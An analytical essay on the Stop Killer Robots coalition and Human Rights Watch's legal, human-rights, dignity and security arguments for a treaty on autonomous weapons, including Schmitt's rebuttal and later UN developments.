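# Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch: the case for autonomous weapons law beyond the laws of war

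## The campaigners and their first case, built on the laws of war

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. These are weapons that, once activated, use sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without a further human decision. Seven NGOs founded the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012. Two more had joined by its public launch in London in April 2013, when it issued *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). It now has more than 300 member organisations.

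Human Rights Watch, a research and advocacy group that had already helped bring about treaties against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, co-founded the campaign. Mary Wareham, a member of its staff, coordinated the campaign until 2021. Most of its reports on autonomous weapons, more than two dozen since 2012, are joint work with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both organizations, wrote the first report, *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012.

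The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, had already proposed a norm against autonomous weapons in 2010, and the British group Article 36 had called for a ban earlier in 2012. But on the day *Losing Humanity* appeared, the political scientist Charli Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the arrival of Human Rights Watch was a watershed. In her research on weapons campaigns, the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) best explained which campaigns became prominent.

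### The weapons

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where, as the ICRC (2026) notes in its current definition.

Some weapons that fit this description are old. In 1980 the US Navy first equipped a ship with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Iron Dome, which fires interceptors at short-range rockets, is a less clear case. *Losing Humanity* describes an operator who must approve each launch almost instantly, though the system can also run automatically. Loitering munitions fly over an area until they find something to attack. The Israeli Harpy flies to its patrol area on its own, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys the source with an explosive warhead. All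 of these weapons attack objects, but the campaigners worried most about machines that would pick out people.

### Two bodies of law and two forums

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, applies only in armed conflict and binds every party to it, including rebel groups. It allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters but not to attack civilians, and they must call off an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. International human rights law applies in peace as well as war and governs how a state treats the people under its power. Under it, police must capture rather than kill, using force as a last resort to protect life, as the ICRC explains in *What is the difference between IHL and human rights law?* IHL can therefore permit shooting an enemy soldier asleep in barracks, while a police officer who shot a sleeping suspect would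 have committed a crime. Where the two conflict during a war, lawyers generally give priority to IHL because it is the more specific law.

Most of the talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose member states meet in Geneva and add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. In November 2026, for example, Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in a final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

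The UN General Assembly includes every UN member state and decides by vote, so no state has a veto there. Its resolutions do not bind states as treaties do, but it can start treaty negotiations. In December 2023 it adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views.

### What *Losing Humanity* argued

Docherty and her colleagues sorted robotic weapons by the part a person plays in each attack. With a human "in the loop", the robot fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it selects and attacks targets while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it does so without any human involvement. Their term "fully autonomous weapon" covered this last group and also any on-the-loop weapon with too little supervision to make a difference. They included these supervised weapons because an operator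 may have very little time to intervene, and because people tend to trust an automated system even against evidence that it is wrong. P. W. Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, had noted that the operator of a land-based Phalanx has half a second to overrule it.

The report said that fully autonomous weapons, by this definition, did not yet exist, though some military and robotics experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. Whether they already existed depended a good deal on how one defined full autonomy. The report listed the Harpy among weapons over which humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force, although it also described the Harpy finding and destroying a radar without a human. The forecast was already out of date some years later, when Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quoted reporting on munitions programmed to attack with no data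 link to their operator.

The legal argument is that IHL permits an attack only after certain judgements, which require human qualities that a machine acting alone lacks. Its attacks would therefore break the law, and civilians would suffer as a result. The report applied this argument to one rule after another.

*Distinction* requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants. In the counterinsurgency wars of the preceding decade, combatants often wore no uniform, so soldiers had to identify them by judging their intentions from their behaviour. The report gives the example of two children with toy guns running close to a soldier, and their frightened mother chasing them and shouting at them to stop. A soldier who understood her fear and saw that the children were playing would hold fire. A robot might detect only two people with guns and a third running towards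 it. The example relies on a claim from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello that a system without emotions cannot predict other people's feelings or actions from its own states. This is the weakest part of the argument. A machine might predict behaviour in some other way, and a commenter under Carpenter's post asked how well soldiers usually read intentions.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An autonomous aircraft might find an enemy leader in a city. The expected harm changes as cars come and go, and a school bus may turn into the street. The value of killing the leader also changes with the course of the war. Courts and armed forces judge such attacks by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. The report denied that anyone could program that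 kind of judgement.

It did take one technical proposal seriously. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had designed an "ethical governor", software that would first run yes-or-no tests to check whether the law or the rules of engagement forbade an attack and whether the orders required it. An algorithm would then weigh likely damage to civilians against the military value of the target, and the weapon could fire only if the attack passed. Arkin thought such machines could outdo soldiers because they would feel no fear or anger and have no urge to save themselves, but he admitted it was too early to know whether the design would work. Docherty and her colleagues replied that no programmer could foresee every situation.

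*Military necessity* allows only the force needed to defeat the enemy, which rules out shooting the wounded. In the campaigners' example, a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once would struggle to tell whether the person on the ground was stunned, faking an injury, lightly hurt or too badly hurt to fight, and might shoot again unnecessarily.

The *Martens clause*, first included in the Hague Convention of 1899, protects people in cases that no treaty covers by appealing to "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience". The report cited a survey that Arkin had helped run as evidence of public conscience. More than half of the participants found killing by an autonomous robot unacceptable, but Arkin regarded the sample as descriptive only. The report conceded that there was no consensus and used weaker language here than on the other rules.

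The campaigners also pointed to an *accountability gap*. Commanders answer for crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent, so a commander who recklessly deployed a dangerous robot could face trial. But that rule would not cover a commander whose robot did something nobody foresaw. A programmer would be guilty of a war crime only for causing it on purpose, and punishing the robot would deter nothing. Victims could in theory sue the manufacturer, but people impoverished and displaced by war are unlikely to bring a case in a foreign court.

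*Losing Humanity* concluded that states should ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty, before they had invested too much in the weapons to give them up. Two days after its publication, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which generally limited fully autonomous systems to non-lethal force for up to ten years. Human Rights Watch (2013) called this in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. That description was generous, because senior officials could waive the limit.

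### Two arguments that reached further

*Losing Humanity* says its "primary concern" is protecting civilians "during times of war". But two of its arguments, which it presents as non-legal checks on killing, fall outside the laws of war.

One argument concerned dictators. Even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people. Robots would feel no sympathy for a crowd and would carry out the order, so a dictator who had them would not need to fear a mutiny. But a government can crush a protest without any armed conflict, and in that case human rights law applies and IHL does not.

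The other concern was that war would become easier to start. Political leaders hesitate partly because their own soldiers may die, and Singer and other military experts believed that drones had already weakened that restraint. IHL doesn't address this either, because it regulates how the parties fight and leaves the decision to go to war to other rules. The report linked the concern to its main theme by adding that the burden of war would shift from soldiers to civilians. Carpenter, who was still reading the report when she replied to her commenter, remarked on how creatively it built wider arguments into the civilian-protection frame. The campaign's launch statement of April 2013 went a little further and warned of a "robotic arms race".

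### Schmitt's reply

Michael Schmitt chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, and *Losing Humanity* had quoted him on how hard proportionality is to apply. In February 2013 he published a rebuttal, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. His main criticism was that the report had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful even against enemy troops, while a rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it.

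On this view, a weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if a force could never, in the weapon's intended use, aim it at lawful targets alone. Schmitt's precedent was the Scud missile, which Iraq fired at cities in 1991. Those attacks were illegal because the missile was too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, but it was lawful against troops in open desert. So a force could lawfully use even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, for instance against a tank formation in remote desert or from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes, provided it could confine the weapon to that area. Schmitt agreed that a system built to hunt people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not make the distinction.

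Schmitt also disputed the comparison with human soldiers. He cited the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, because they believed it was descending to attack. The ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Human Rights Watch had cited the same disaster as a warning about automated defences, since the official inquiry also recommended a closer look at the system's design. To the argument that human soldiers can feel compassion, Schmitt answered that emotions had also driven the atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans.

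He partly conceded the point on proportionality, doubting that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage well. His solution was for people to set a cautious limit in advance on the expected civilian harm allowed when attacking one tank, and a somewhat higher limit for a concentration of tanks. Operators would adjust these limits as the war changed. This keeps human judgement in the process, but people make that judgement early, so it is only as good as the operators' forecast of what the weapon will encounter.

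Schmitt's most awkward point for the campaigners was that their report had left out the rule that attackers must choose the available means that will harm civilians least without giving up military advantage. Under this rule, IHL already forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one could do the same job with less harm to civilians and no great risk to its operator. If the autonomous weapon would do less harm, a ban would deprive commanders of the safer weapon. Schmitt thought it premature to decide before anyone had fielded such a system.

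He was less convincing on accountability. He showed that a person can be held legally responsible for programming a robot to commit war crimes, or for sending one that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded area. *Losing Humanity* had already accepted that reckless commanders could be liable. The problem it raised was unlawful killings that no one intended or could have foreseen, and he did not say who would be responsible for those.

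Still, the reply seriously weakened the argument from "these weapons would break the law in a city" to "states should ban them everywhere". It also meant the campaigners would have to argue their case again for each weapon and setting as sensors and software improved. Military lawyers and scholars still press the point, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) again accuses critics of misunderstanding the rule. Carpenter's commenter had warned in November 2012 that danger to civilians was "a weak foundation" for the case and would leave the movement mired in disputes about the limits of AI. The commenter thought it better to start from a right not to be killed on the decision of a machine. Carpenter answered that campaigns often change how they frame an issue as they go.

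There was good reason to look beyond IHL. Schmitt's example of tanks in the desert has no bearing on an armed robot facing demonstrators, and more accurate sensors would not satisfy people who object to machines making the decision at all, or who fear that governments will fight more wars. This doesn't show that his article changed the campaigners' minds. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, Human Rights Watch gave a simpler reason for taking up human rights law, which was that police forces, as well as armies, are likely to use these weapons. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had published their first report on human rights law and these weapons in May 2014.

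## The human rights argument: policing, protest and dignity

Until 2014 most of the debate about autonomous weapons was about war. Bonnie Docherty criticised this focus in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, arguing that police and state security forces will want these weapons too. When they use them outside a war, human rights law applies, and it permits killing much less often than IHL does. Docherty argued that a machine acting alone cannot make the judgements human rights law demands, so any new rules must also cover the weapons' use outside war. She developed the argument at greater length in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). In a press release about that report, the International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), she named border control as another likely use.

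### From the battlefield to the street

The first premise is a forecast based on what happened with earlier weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, recalled in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that armies had at first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance. Armed drones then spread easily beyond recognised battlefields, and states used them to kill suspected terrorists in places where there might be no armed conflict. Heyns feared that governments would also turn autonomous weapons on their own people, to suppress demonstrations or fight "wars" on drugs. A year later he said that police use of these weapons "is coming", according to ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*.

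Police have used a robot to kill, but a person controlled it. In July 2016 Dallas police sent a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge towards a gunman who had murdered five officers, and detonated the charge. In late 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let its police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed itself a week later after a public outcry.

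The closest example of use at a border is the armed sentry robot that South Korea placed in the demilitarised zone facing North Korea. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2014 that it needed a human order to fire, while Heyns noted that it also had an "automatic mode". It is weak evidence about immigration police, because the zone is a military frontier between two countries that never signed a peace treaty. In 2019 the members of the UN Human Rights Committee, who oversee the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, agreed that autonomous weapons for policing protests were not yet available, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019).

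None of these cases shows police letting a machine make the decision. The forecast is still plausible, especially for counterterrorism, where governments have already used one military technology outside war.

### What an officer must ask before shooting

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids states to deprive anyone of life "arbitrarily". Two UN documents spell out what this means for police. The General Assembly adopted the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials in 1979, and a UN congress on crime prevention adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms in 1990. Neither is a treaty, but the Human Rights Committee expects police to follow both. Lethal force must pass three tests.

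*Necessity* means that police may use force only when they strictly need it, and firearms only against a grave threat of death or serious injury. *Proportionality* means that officers must show restraint and use no more force than the threat warrants. *Last resort* means that they must first try milder methods, including persuasion and negotiation, unless these have no chance of working. They may kill intentionally only when nothing else will protect life. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, its 2018 interpretation of the right to life, rules out shooting an escaping prisoner who endangers nobody.

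Suppose a masked protester walks towards a police line carrying a wooden prop that looks like a rifle, which he means as a comment on the government. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*, the officers must presume that the demonstration is peaceful. They may not treat the mask alone as a sign of violent intent, since people also wear masks to make a point or to protect their privacy. Carrying an object that looks like a weapon is not necessarily enough to treat him as violent either. The officers have to consider local gun laws and customs, any evidence that he means harm, and how much danger the object adds.

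An officer facing someone with a rifle might watch how he holds it and whether the people around him are laughing or running away. She calls to him to stop and put it down, and may be able to gain time by stepping behind a vehicle. If she still has to use force, she must use the minimum, and she may shoot only at him and only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Once he drops the rifle and the danger has passed, she must stop using force.

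A soldier in wartime has to ask almost none of this about an enemy fighter, whose status alone makes him a lawful target unless he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, Heyns attributed this difference to the state's duty to the people under its protection, which it does not owe to enemies in war.

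This contrast makes the campaigners' case stronger for policing than for war. Identifying members of an enemy army is a classification task, and software may become good at it where fighters wear uniforms. The police tests concern what one person is about to do and what else might stop him, and even perfect recognition of rifles would not settle either question.

But the right to life adds little to the case about the battlefield. It still applies in war, yet the UN Human Rights Committee and Docherty both accept that killing in accordance with IHL is generally not arbitrary. The attack on tanks in the desert in Schmitt's example would be as lawful under human rights law as under the laws of war.

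### Could a machine apply the tests?

In 2014 Docherty argued that no designer could program a robot for every situation. She said a robot would miss cues such as tone of voice and body language, and was unlikely to be intelligent enough to "talk down" a dangerous person. People might also not know how to behave in front of a robot, and it could mistake their confusion for a threat. She cited a 2013 public letter in which more than 270 roboticists and other scientists doubted that the technology would ever be adequate.

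Some of this has aged badly. AI systems now hold long spoken conversations and describe what people in a video are doing, without being programmed for each situation. The 2025 report allows for weapons that learn from data, but Human Rights Watch still saw little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a person could. It also repeated the claim from *Losing Humanity* that a system without emotions cannot predict people's emotions. Neither looks like a permanent limit. The remaining doubt is about reliability. A system that describes scenes correctly most of the time is still far from reliable enough to kill based on those descriptions in a noisy crowd, where some people may be trying to fool its cameras.

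A harder objection is that a robot could wait before shooting. The Basic Principles allow an officer to shoot in self-defence, but a machine has no life to defend, so it could let the man with the wooden rifle walk up to it. Heyns raised this point about soldiers. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is an enemy may shoot immediately to survive, whereas a robot could go closer and fire only if fired upon. It would not act out of panic or revenge, and it might disarm or immobilise people instead of killing them.

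Docherty answers that a machine without fear also lacks the natural inhibition that makes most people reluctant to kill, but this is a weak answer to a machine instructed to wait. A better answer is that the patience comes from keeping the officer out of danger, which a remote-controlled robot does equally well while leaving the decision with a person. Patience also helps less when the man is threatening bystanders, because someone may die while the machine waits. A robot that captures people is still using force on them. Heyns made this point at the Geneva talks in 2016 and wanted the same human control over such robots, according to Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament meetings.

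Heyns thought that a machine which only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with IHL, but that one which had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. In policing, the most favourable case is a machine that fires only at someone already shooting into a crowd. It would still have to tell the attacker from a person shooting back in self-defence, which Docherty lists among the distinctions a machine cannot make. "Cannot" is therefore too strong for the third premise. It is easier to defend the claim that nobody should assume a machine can, and that may be enough for a weapon used on the public.

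### The other rights

The 2014 report covered the right to life, the right to a remedy and the principle of dignity. In 2025 Docherty added peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy. Some of these objections would hold even if the machines worked well.

Part of the case about *peaceful assembly* repeats the one about the right to life, since a machine that cannot tell a violent protester from a peaceful one cannot police a march lawfully. The new part is that people may stay at home if they fear that machines will fire on them. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, thinks that the threat alone could help keep tyrants in power, so the dictator described in *Losing Humanity* might benefit even from robots that never fired. More accurate weapons would not remove this fear, and could make it worse for anyone the government wanted to find. Ordinary surveillance has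 a similar effect, though, and police in France and Hong Kong have already used drones to record protesters.

The case about *non-discrimination* depends much more on technical faults. Docherty cites a test of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. The error rate for light-skinned men was at most 0.8 per cent, but for darker-skinned women it was more than 20 per cent in one system and more than 34 per cent in the other two. That study dates from 2018 and is a poor guide to current software. In a more troubling example, a researcher found that a model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. When the researcher gave the model more data, its confidence in the wrong prediction increased.

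Better engineering might fix such errors, but it could not stop a government from sending accurate weapons mainly into the neighbourhoods of one minority. The international lawyer Thompson Chengeta expects states to use autonomous weapons largely where they already violate the rights of people of colour and Muslim civilians. A government can target a minority with human patrols too, but Docherty replies that people can learn to check their biases and can be held accountable for them.

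*Privacy* is the weakest of the three additions. Docherty argues that developers would probably need mass surveillance to train and test weapons that use AI, but that depends on the design. A weapon that homes in on radar signals needs no personal data, and developers could train some other systems on volunteers or simulations. The objection also applies to surveillance software that never controls a weapon. As Docherty points out, privacy does complicate efforts to fix bias, because collecting more data about a minority means watching that minority more closely.

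The accountability gap described in the first report also affects the *right to a remedy*. The covenant requires states to provide an effective remedy when they violate someone's rights, which includes prosecuting those responsible for arbitrary killings and compensating victims. The Basic Principles make senior police officers answerable on much the same terms as military commanders, so they would not be answerable for unlawful force they could not have foreseen. US law also shields many defence contractors from lawsuits over the weapons they make.

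More accurate machines would produce fewer such cases, but they would not make it clearer whom to blame for the rest. New laws might make that clearer. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before a weapon is used, fitting recording devices and reviewing the footage after every lethal use. The state is still responsible under international law for what its police do, so a family could seek compensation from it even if no individual was at fault, though there might be nobody to punish.

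### Dignity and digital dehumanisation

Human Rights Watch argued from dignity in 2014, saying that letting a machine decide to kill conflicts with the worth of the person it kills, because a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life or the significance of its loss. In the 2025 version of the argument, Docherty wrote that the use of force must be judged by the process behind it as well as by its consequences, and that the concern would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

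She gave two further grounds. One is that machines lack compassion, which sometimes leads people to spare someone they could lawfully kill. The other is that machines select people by matching sensor readings, such as weight, heat or sound, against a profile that developers wrote earlier, when no particular life was at stake. Campaigners call this digital dehumanisation, meaning that software reduces people to data points that a machine acts on. Heyns (2017) described the person who activates such a weapon as "psychologically" absent when it fires. A drone pilot, by contrast, is far away but still decides in the moment to shoot.

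Unlike the police tests, this argument applies fully on the battlefield. Heyns meant it to cover enemy fighters as well as civilians. He wrote in 2013 that letting robots decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they saved lives on average, and that if so, nothing else could justify using them. Supporting a ban on these grounds therefore means accepting that it could lead to more deaths.

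The victim may gain little in return. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist whom Docherty quotes on robots' lack of empathy, examined the dignity argument in a 2019 article, *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. She agreed that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses of the word, but said that other weapons and technologies do too. For that reason, and because the word is ambiguous, she advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. An artillery crew firing at a map reference, for example, knows nothing about the people there, and an officer who shoots out of racial hatred shows no respect for his victim's worth.

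Docherty answered the comparison with bad officers in the International Human Rights Clinic's press release. People often violate human rights egregiously, she said, but unlike machines they are able to uphold them. Heyns had argued more fully that soldiers are capable of depravity, but some show mercy beyond what the law requires, which machines built only to meet the legal minimum never would. As for other weapons, he pointed out that states had banned landmines partly because they leave the killing to a device.

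These replies give a reason to keep a person in the decision, but they don't guarantee that the person will show mercy. They also leave it unclear how much the person has to do. Armies already use software that recommends targets. Human Rights Watch does not count it as an autonomous weapon, because a human still has to act on the recommendation, but that human may know the target only as data. If the objection is to digital dehumanisation, a person's quick approval does little to address it.

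### If human rights law already forbids it

UN experts have moved towards declaring these weapons unlawful under existing law. In 2013 Heyns asked only for national moratoria. Three years later he and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, wrote a report on the policing of assemblies, *Joint report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights to freedom* (Kiai and Heyns, 2016). They called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control, and said that police using advanced technology must "remain personally in control" of the release of force. In *UN rapporteurs call for ban*, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the change from a moratorium to a ban and urged states to respond.

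The Human Rights Committee's two comments differ in strength. General Comment 36 covers both war and peace, but its restriction is conditional. Under it, states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement "unless it has been established" that their use respects the right to life and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the weapons' supporters but does not ban the weapons outright.

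General Comment 37 allows no such exception. Heyns was the UN Human Rights Committee's rapporteur for the draft. During the committee's debate, one member asked to replace "should never" with "shall never". Under the final text, fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". But that sentence applies only to assemblies and only to weapons that can use lethal force. A few weeks earlier, Michelle Bachelet, the UN human rights chief, had endorsed broader wording that included less-lethal weapons.

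PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has published a proposal under which states would recognise that existing law already prohibits lethal weapons that select and kill people without meaningful human control. They would then write new rules for partly autonomous weapons, eventually in a convention. The proposal is partly consistent with the objection that a treaty is redundant if a robot may not lawfully shoot demonstrators today.

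Relying on existing law is a problem because each government applies it to its own weapons. General comments carry authority as interpretations of the covenant, but they do not bind states as the covenant does. A police ministry could claim that its new system passed the test in General Comment 36, and a court might examine that claim only after someone had died. In 2014 Docherty also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm.

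That is a good argument for setting clear rules in advance, at least for governments that usually obey them. The argument is weaker for a ruler who already has protesters shot in breach of the covenant, since he could refuse to join a new treaty or break that one too. A treaty's effect on him would depend largely on whether other countries still built the weapons and sold them to him.

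## The security argument: arms races, proliferation and easier wars

Campaigners treat the sale of autonomous weapons to repressive rulers as a security issue, along with several other dangers in relations between states. IHL and human rights law do little to address these dangers, since neither limits how many weapons a state may build or how fast.

Human Rights Watch covered the security argument in three sentences of its 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general. It warned of an arms race, of weapons reaching states and armed groups that disregard international law, of a lower threshold for war, and of conflicts that escalate uncontrollably because machines act so quickly. These four claims are separate, since two great powers could race each other, or start a war by accident, without the weapons spreading to anyone else. A militia with home-made autonomous drones would be dangerous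 even if no great power had any.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) explained how each of these things might happen, drawing on the Cold War and on experience with remote-controlled drones. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a scholar of international relations, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Their article calls for a ban, so it is a fuller version of the campaigners' case rather than an independent assessment of it.

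### Arms races

A drone operator needs time to see what is happening and decide what to do, and radio signals take time to travel. A machine that decides for itself can fire sooner. If one air force takes its operators out of the decision, a rival that keeps them in can expect to lose. Neither can be sure how far the other has automated its weapons, so each has reason to assume the other is ahead.

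In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate decisions to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in electronic warfare. But if a competitor proved more willing to delegate, he added, the Americans would have to decide "how we can best compete".

Recent American policy suggests that this restraint has weakened. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) criticises a January 2026 Defense Department memo that calls for faster adoption of AI to achieve "Military AI Dominance". The memo apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On 27 February the department also rejected the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US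 citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk" and quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

This is good evidence of military competition and of similar pressure on companies, since the company that refused lost out to a rival. It is weaker evidence of an arms race in the strict sense. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment, under which a deployment is destabilising if the other side is likely to respond with its own and provoke a still larger one. A memo about dominance doesn't show that the United States was responding to a particular Russian or Chinese weapon. Human Rights Watch did not mention an arms race in its criticism. It wrote mainly about danger to civilians, accountability and bias, though it feared that the rest of the world would follow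 the United States.

### Proliferation

A state that wants nuclear weapons needs ore, centrifuges and a huge government programme, and other states can try to block the supplies. Autonomous weapons depend much more on parts that civilian companies sell to anyone. Altmann and Sauer give the example of lidar, a laser sensor that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. Its price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The rest of the technology is largely software, which people can copy or steal by hacking.

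They concluded that any country already developing remote-controlled armed drones could obtain autonomous weapons with some military use. The number of countries with armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Even in 2017, they wrote, an engineer could make such a drone fire whenever a simple program recognised a pattern. A professional army would reject such a crude weapon, but a terrorist group that doesn't care whom it hits might accept it. Hamas, Hizbullah and the Islamic State had already used armed drones. AI researchers had made the same prediction in a 2015 open letter that called autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", according to Associated Press' *New report calls for ban on 'killer robots' amid UN meeting* (2016).

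Of the four claims, this one has the best support from experience, because armed drones have already spread in this way. Autonomous drones have spread more slowly than the letter implied. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have been used in combat in a few cases, but there has been no widespread rollout. Armed groups may also have limited need for them. A remote-controlled drone is enough to attack a crowd, and autonomy mainly helps groups that face radio jamming or want to launch more drones than they have pilots.

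### Easier wars

*Losing Humanity* had already argued that leaders would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. But this argument also applies to remote-controlled drones, which keep soldiers out of danger and which the campaigners do not propose to ban. Christof Heyns was describing drones with human pilots when he wrote that they make it easier for states to use deadly force on each other's territory.

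Altmann and Sauer have a better argument about autonomy itself. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 tiny Perdix drones that coordinated their own flight. Such drones could be cheap enough to throw away, and a large swarm attacking from all sides would be very hard to stop. Each could carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that would be enough to kill a political leader or wreck an antenna. Altmann and Sauer argue that low cost, safety for the attacker's soldiers and the weakness of the defence together reward whoever attacks first, though they accept that low cost alone does not make anyone use a weapon.

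That argument is narrower than the campaigners' version, since it concerns surprise attacks more than wars in general. The evidence for it is also thin. Altmann and Sauer say war games have confirmed that governments use force more readily when they have unmanned systems, and cite a 2016 exercise by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but players in an exercise don't have to face voters or real casualties.

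### Escalation that nobody chose

Suppose that two hostile states have swarms of drones patrolling close to each other during a crisis. One swarm's software misidentifies a glint of sunlight as the flame of a rocket. It has only a fraction of a second to react before it could lose its drones, so it fires. The other side's software detects a real attack and fires back. The two states are now at war before either government knows about it, even though both programs worked as their designers intended.

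Neither side could test this encounter in advance, because neither has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer point to similar accidents in business. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading played an essential part, American share prices collapsed until the market's circuit breakers suspended trading. States have no authority above them that could suspend fighting between their weapons in the same way. During the Cold War, early-warning systems gave false alarms because of sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. But missiles took at least ten minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so people had time to check.

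The examples show that programs can interact in ways nobody intended, but not that generals would let them start a war. Generals have a selfish reason not to, since a fault at machine speed could also destroy their own forces. As Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, the mechanism requires two sides with similar weapons, so it doesn't apply to a war against a militia. The stakes are much higher among nuclear powers. Autonomous craft might one day track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and a government that feared losing its submarines might feel pressure to act early even if the threat was exaggerated.

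### A small part of the campaign's case

The campaigners have never argued any of this at comparable length in their UN statements. In 2014 Human Rights Watch mentioned the arms race in one clause of the summary of its human rights report, warning that even if engineers could eventually overcome the technical problems, states that failed to ban the weapons might deploy them too early and "spark an international robotic arms race". In 2024 it cited Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) for most of its security claims and a study by the research organisation RAND for the one about escalation.

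The coalition has also said little about security in its statements to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots mentioned "security concerns" only at the end of a list that began with ethics. Stop Killer Robots (2022) warned once of proliferation. The coalition said more in 2024, telling delegates that states were already looking to compete for military advantage and that the weapons could escalate conflicts. Stop Killer Robots (2025) again listed security among other concerns. It mentioned growing private investment in autonomous weapons but not an arms race, and used the word "race" only in calling for rules, in the phrase "the race to regulate".

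Both groups' 2024 submissions to the secretary-general give security less space than other concerns. Human Rights Watch set out its concerns in eight paragraphs, most of them on law, accountability and dignity, and put security last. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) mentions security in passing and adds one sentence near the end about Russian and American weapons programmes. It has far more on human control and on weapons that target people. A critic in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* complained that activists' moral and legal arguments dominated the debate while people alluded to the strategic consequences only "nebulously". This criticism is fair of the campaigners' UN statements, but not of Altmann and Sauer.

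Governments have nevertheless taken up the same four concerns. On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In its preamble, member states expressed concern about an emerging arms race, miscalculations, "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts and proliferation", including to armed groups. The passage imposes no obligations, and in the same preamble member states acknowledged that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. The similar wording does not show that campaigners influenced the resolution, because the secretary-general had also collected views from governments, scientists and industry.

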